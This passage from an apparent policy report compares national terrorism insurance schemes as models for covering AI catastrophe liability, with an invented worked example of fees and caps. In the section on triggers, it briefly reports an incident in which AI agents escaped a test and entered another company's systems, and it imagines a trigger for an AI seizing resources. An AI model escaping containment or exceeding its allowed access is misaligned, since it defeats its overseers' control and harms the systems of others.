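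His answer is to encourage them to form a mutual, and to threaten that, if they do not, insurers will have to provide the cover jointly. He would also forbid developers to use captives. Otherwise, Google could meet the requirement through a subsidiary, and no outsider with money at stake would examine its risks.

An AI law modelled on Australia's approach would stop liability insurers from excluding AI catastrophes but let them choose whether to buy state reinsurance. It would go against current practice in the United States, where state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to CSIS. Insurers might stop selling developers any liability cover unless the state gave them an unlimited guarantee, as France did in 2001.

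### A flat or risk-based price

Spain's flat rate does little harm in terrorism cover, because a higher price would not make an attack on a building much less likely. A flat rate for AI would give up the scheme's best chance to prevent accidents. In his 2024 paper on state indemnity, Trout points out that American nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on a plant's maximum power. The fee gave them a reason to build smaller plants, but not to run them more safely.

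Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, so Trout proposes estimating it by surveying experts, including developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer, predict how others will answer, and are paid if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% put the annual chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and the group expected only 15% to do so, those 30% are paid. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most others are honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimates when setting its fee.

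This method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers can still all be wrong in the same direction. Trout's sample question is about a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer could pay the same as a careless one that used the same amount. To distinguish between them, the survey would have to ask about each company, and most outside experts would not know enough to answer.

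*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests using audits instead. Developers would issue catastrophe bonds and pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent safety index. But auditors need access to the models, and developers restrict access to some of the most dangerous ones. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from their own classified tests.

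An AI scheme could also start with a few broad premium tiers, like ARPC's three rates for terrorism. Inspectors would only have to judge which developers were clearly safer than others, without estimating the exact probability of a catastrophe. Even rough tiers would give developers in the worst tier a reason to improve.

### One peril or a list

GAREAT and Extremus each cover essentially one peril. A scheme that covered only AI catastrophes would have to decide whether AI had caused each loss, which could take years if a person had also made a mistake. Spain's list of perils avoids some disputes over cause, because the Consorcio pays for riot damage whatever started the riot. A similar list for AI could include long power cuts, large industrial explosions and payment system failures, whatever their cause.

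Such a list would cover many accidents that private insurers already handle, and ordinary policyholders would pay for AI developers' mistakes. A high threshold would exclude those accidents, because the scheme would pay only when total losses were too large for private insurers. But policyholders would still pay for developers' mistakes unless the scheme could recover money from the developers.

In his 2025 article, Trout prefers a scheme limited to specific catastrophes, because an insurer that covered nothing else would have to employ people who understood them. If the law instead required policies of around $100 million covering every kind of AI loss, he thinks insurers would give catastrophes much less attention. One industry insider told him that, at worst, the work would go to someone who was already busy.

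### Saving the premium or returning it

The Consorcio saves premiums to pay for catastrophes, but premiums from five AI developers would take far too long to build up. Reti and Weil think a leading developer might plausibly pay about $10 million a year for catastrophe cover. At that rate, premiums from five developers would take 200 years to reach $10 billion, ignoring interest. At the Consorcio's income of about €640 million a year, saving €10 billion would take less than 16 years.

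Buying cover with the same money would provide more protection at the start. Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want 10 to 14% a year, so premiums of $50 million would buy only $350 million to $500 million of cover. Investors would also worry that an AI catastrophe would bring down their technology shares. A scheme that saved its premiums would have the same problem if it invested them in technology shares.

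The state could also lend the scheme money at the start, as Australia can in effect do with its cyclone pool. But that pool can repay a loan from premiums on millions of properties. If an AI catastrophe put one or two of the five developers out of business, the others might be unable to repay the loan.

A mutual could return unspent premium to its members, as GAREAT does. Developers would then gain from one another's safety, because an accident at one company would cost the others their refund. But, like GAREAT, the scheme would not build up reserves in years with few claims.

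In his paper on state indemnity, Trout proposes using the fees to support safety research. The government would add most to projects that many developers chose to fund. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave €1 million each, the project would receive €25 million, of which the government would pay €20 million. If a single developer gave €5 million, the government would add nothing. Spending the fees on research could reduce the risk sooner than building up a reserve, but it would leave less money for victims.

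### A fictional scheme

Suppose a country has five AI developers, A to E, and each is liable for catastrophes its models cause. The responsible developer pays the first €0.5 billion through its own insurance. All five share losses between €0.5 billion and €10 billion equally, and the state pays above that. A fault in E's model causes €60 billion in losses. The table compares an unlimited state guarantee with one capped at €30 billion. All the numbers are invented.

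| Who pays (€ billion) | Capped guarantee | Unlimited guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| E's own insurance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The five developers together | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| The state | 30 | 50 |
| Victims, through reduced claims | 20 | 0 |

With the cap, victims receive two-thirds of what they are owed. Either way, E and its insurer pay €2.4 billion, or 4% of the loss, and each of the other developers pays €1.9 billion for an accident it did not cause. That gives the others a strong reason to check on E, one of the advantages Trout and colleagues expect from a mutual. But E may not want competitors to examine its models, so the pool would need independent inspectors.

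The state also has to set a fee for its guarantee. Suppose that A, B, C and D each have a one-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a €60 billion loss. E tests its models less and has a one-in-1,000 chance. If the total fee equals the state's expected cost, the developers pay these amounts:

| Annual fee (€ million) | A, B, C and D, each | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped guarantee, flat rate | 8.4 | 8.4 | 42 |
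| Capped guarantee, priced by risk | 3 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlimited guarantee, flat rate | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| Unlimited guarantee, priced by risk | 5 | 50 | 70 |

Suppose E could become as safe as the others by spending €15 million a year on testing. Under the capped guarantee, this would reduce the state's expected cost by €27 million. If the state priced by risk, E's fee would fall by the same amount, which would more than cover the cost of testing.

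With a flat rate, the total fee would fall from €42 million to €15 million, and each developer would pay €3 million. E would save only €5.4 million, while its competitors would save the other €21.6 million. E would also be less likely to have to pay a share of the losses from a catastrophe, but that is worth only about €2 million a year. On cost alone, E would not do the testing.

The fees for an unlimited guarantee depend heavily on guesses about the worst cases. If one catastrophe in ten cost €1,000 billion instead of €60 billion, those fees would nearly triple. The fees for the capped guarantee would not change, because the state would still pay €30 billion each time. However, victims of the larger catastrophe would receive only 4% of their losses.

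The cost depends just as much on the probabilities. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the cover each year for their bonds. At that rate, the capped guarantee would cost €600 million a year, 14 times the total in the table.

### Payment without proof of intent

A scheme for AI accidents needs a trigger that does not depend on anyone's aims. CSIS says the law should define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of roughly $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They did not settle until January 2024.

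Reti and Weil compare several triggers for catastrophe bonds, and a state scheme would face much the same choice.

| Trigger | When the scheme pays | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders a developer to pay damages | Payment follows a finding of liability | Victims wait for the court |
| Measured event | For example, an AI system takes control of more than a set amount of resources | Fast payment | The event may not match the damage |
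| Total losses | AI-related losses across the industry pass a set amount | No need to decide which developer was at fault | Each developer has less reason to be careful |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a measured event can be a poor guide to the harm done. AI agents escaped from a test and entered another company's systems, which would have met a trigger based on such events, although they caused no reported physical damage. A medical model that gave slightly wrong advice to millions of patients might do far more harm without meeting any trigger of this kind. Leung and colleagues likewise warn that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not correspond closely to insured losses.

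Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured event could move money into a protected account, and the scheme would pay it out once a court had confirmed liability. This would secure the money early, but victims would still wait for it. A state scheme could instead make partial payments at once and pay the rest later, as Australia can after a terrorist attack by lowering its reduction percentage.

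With a trigger based on total losses, someone must still decide which losses AI caused. They must also decide what counts as one event, because a faulty model could harm thousands of companies over several months. GAREAT's large-risks section avoids the second decision by adding up losses over a year, and an AI scheme could do the same.

Whoever certifies the event should have a deadline, unlike Australia's minister, who has none for terrorism. A government might be slow to announce that one of its leading technology companies had caused a catastrophe. Australia's cyclone pool is a better model, because notice from the weather bureau starts a 24-hour deadline. A technical agency could give that notice for AI, though establishing why a model failed is much harder than tracking a storm.

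### Reducing the state's share over time

In his paper on state indemnity, Trout recommends that the programme either have an expiry date or shift more of the risk to private companies as they become able to carry it. An expiry date forces the government to review the guarantee, but governments often renew it, as France has done with GAREAT. The US Congress has also extended the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law of 1957, until 2065, according to CSIS.

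Short terms also create uncertainty, as the late renewals at Extremus did for German companies. For AI the problem could be worse, because a model released this year might cause an accident several years later. The law would have to specify whether a guarantee that had since expired still covered that accident.

Raising the private layers is more gradual. In the fictional scheme, the layer of losses that developers share could grow by €1 billion a year for ten years, so that the state would start to pay at €20 billion instead of €10 billion. Under the unlimited guarantee, the state's share of a €60 billion loss would then fall from €50 billion to €40 billion. But each developer might have to pay €3.9 billion after an accident, up from €1.9 billion, and a smaller company might not survive that. France has slowly raised its threshold in this way.

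The state can also reduce its share by leaving victims with more of the loss, as happened in Germany. If the fictional state cut its cap from €30 billion to €20 billion, developers would pay no more, and victims' unpaid losses would rise from €20 billion to €30 billion.

### Losses abroad and losses too large to pay

Terrorism insurance schemes are national, and a terrorist attack usually does most of its damage in one country. A widely used AI model could cause losses in many countries on the same day. CSIS contrasts this with nuclear power in the United States, where a single regulator oversees about a hundred reactors at known sites.

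If an American scheme covered all of American developers' liability for an AI catastrophe, American taxpayers could end up paying victims all over the world. If it covered only victims in the United States, victims elsewhere would have to sue a developer that might already be bankrupt.

Spain could protect its own residents by adding AI accidents to the Consorcio's list, but it would have little control over how a foreign developer tested its models. Spain already makes foreign insurers collect the Consorcio's surcharge, and it could put a similar charge on AI services sold there, varying it with the developer's safety record. A developer could easily ignore a charge from a single small country, but might respond to one from the whole European Union.

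Some losses could exceed what any government can pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Tax revenue would fall just as claims on the guarantee arrived, so even under an unlimited guarantee the state could pay only as much as it could borrow.

No payment could compensate for human extinction, and Trout accepts in his paper on state indemnity that governments could not be held financially accountable for it. He argues that the fee could still discourage dangerous training runs, much as a pollution tax discourages pollution. But if a training run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing €100 trillion of harm, the fee would be €10 billion. Few developers could pay that, so the fee would work much like a ban, which a government could impose without an insurance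 scheme.
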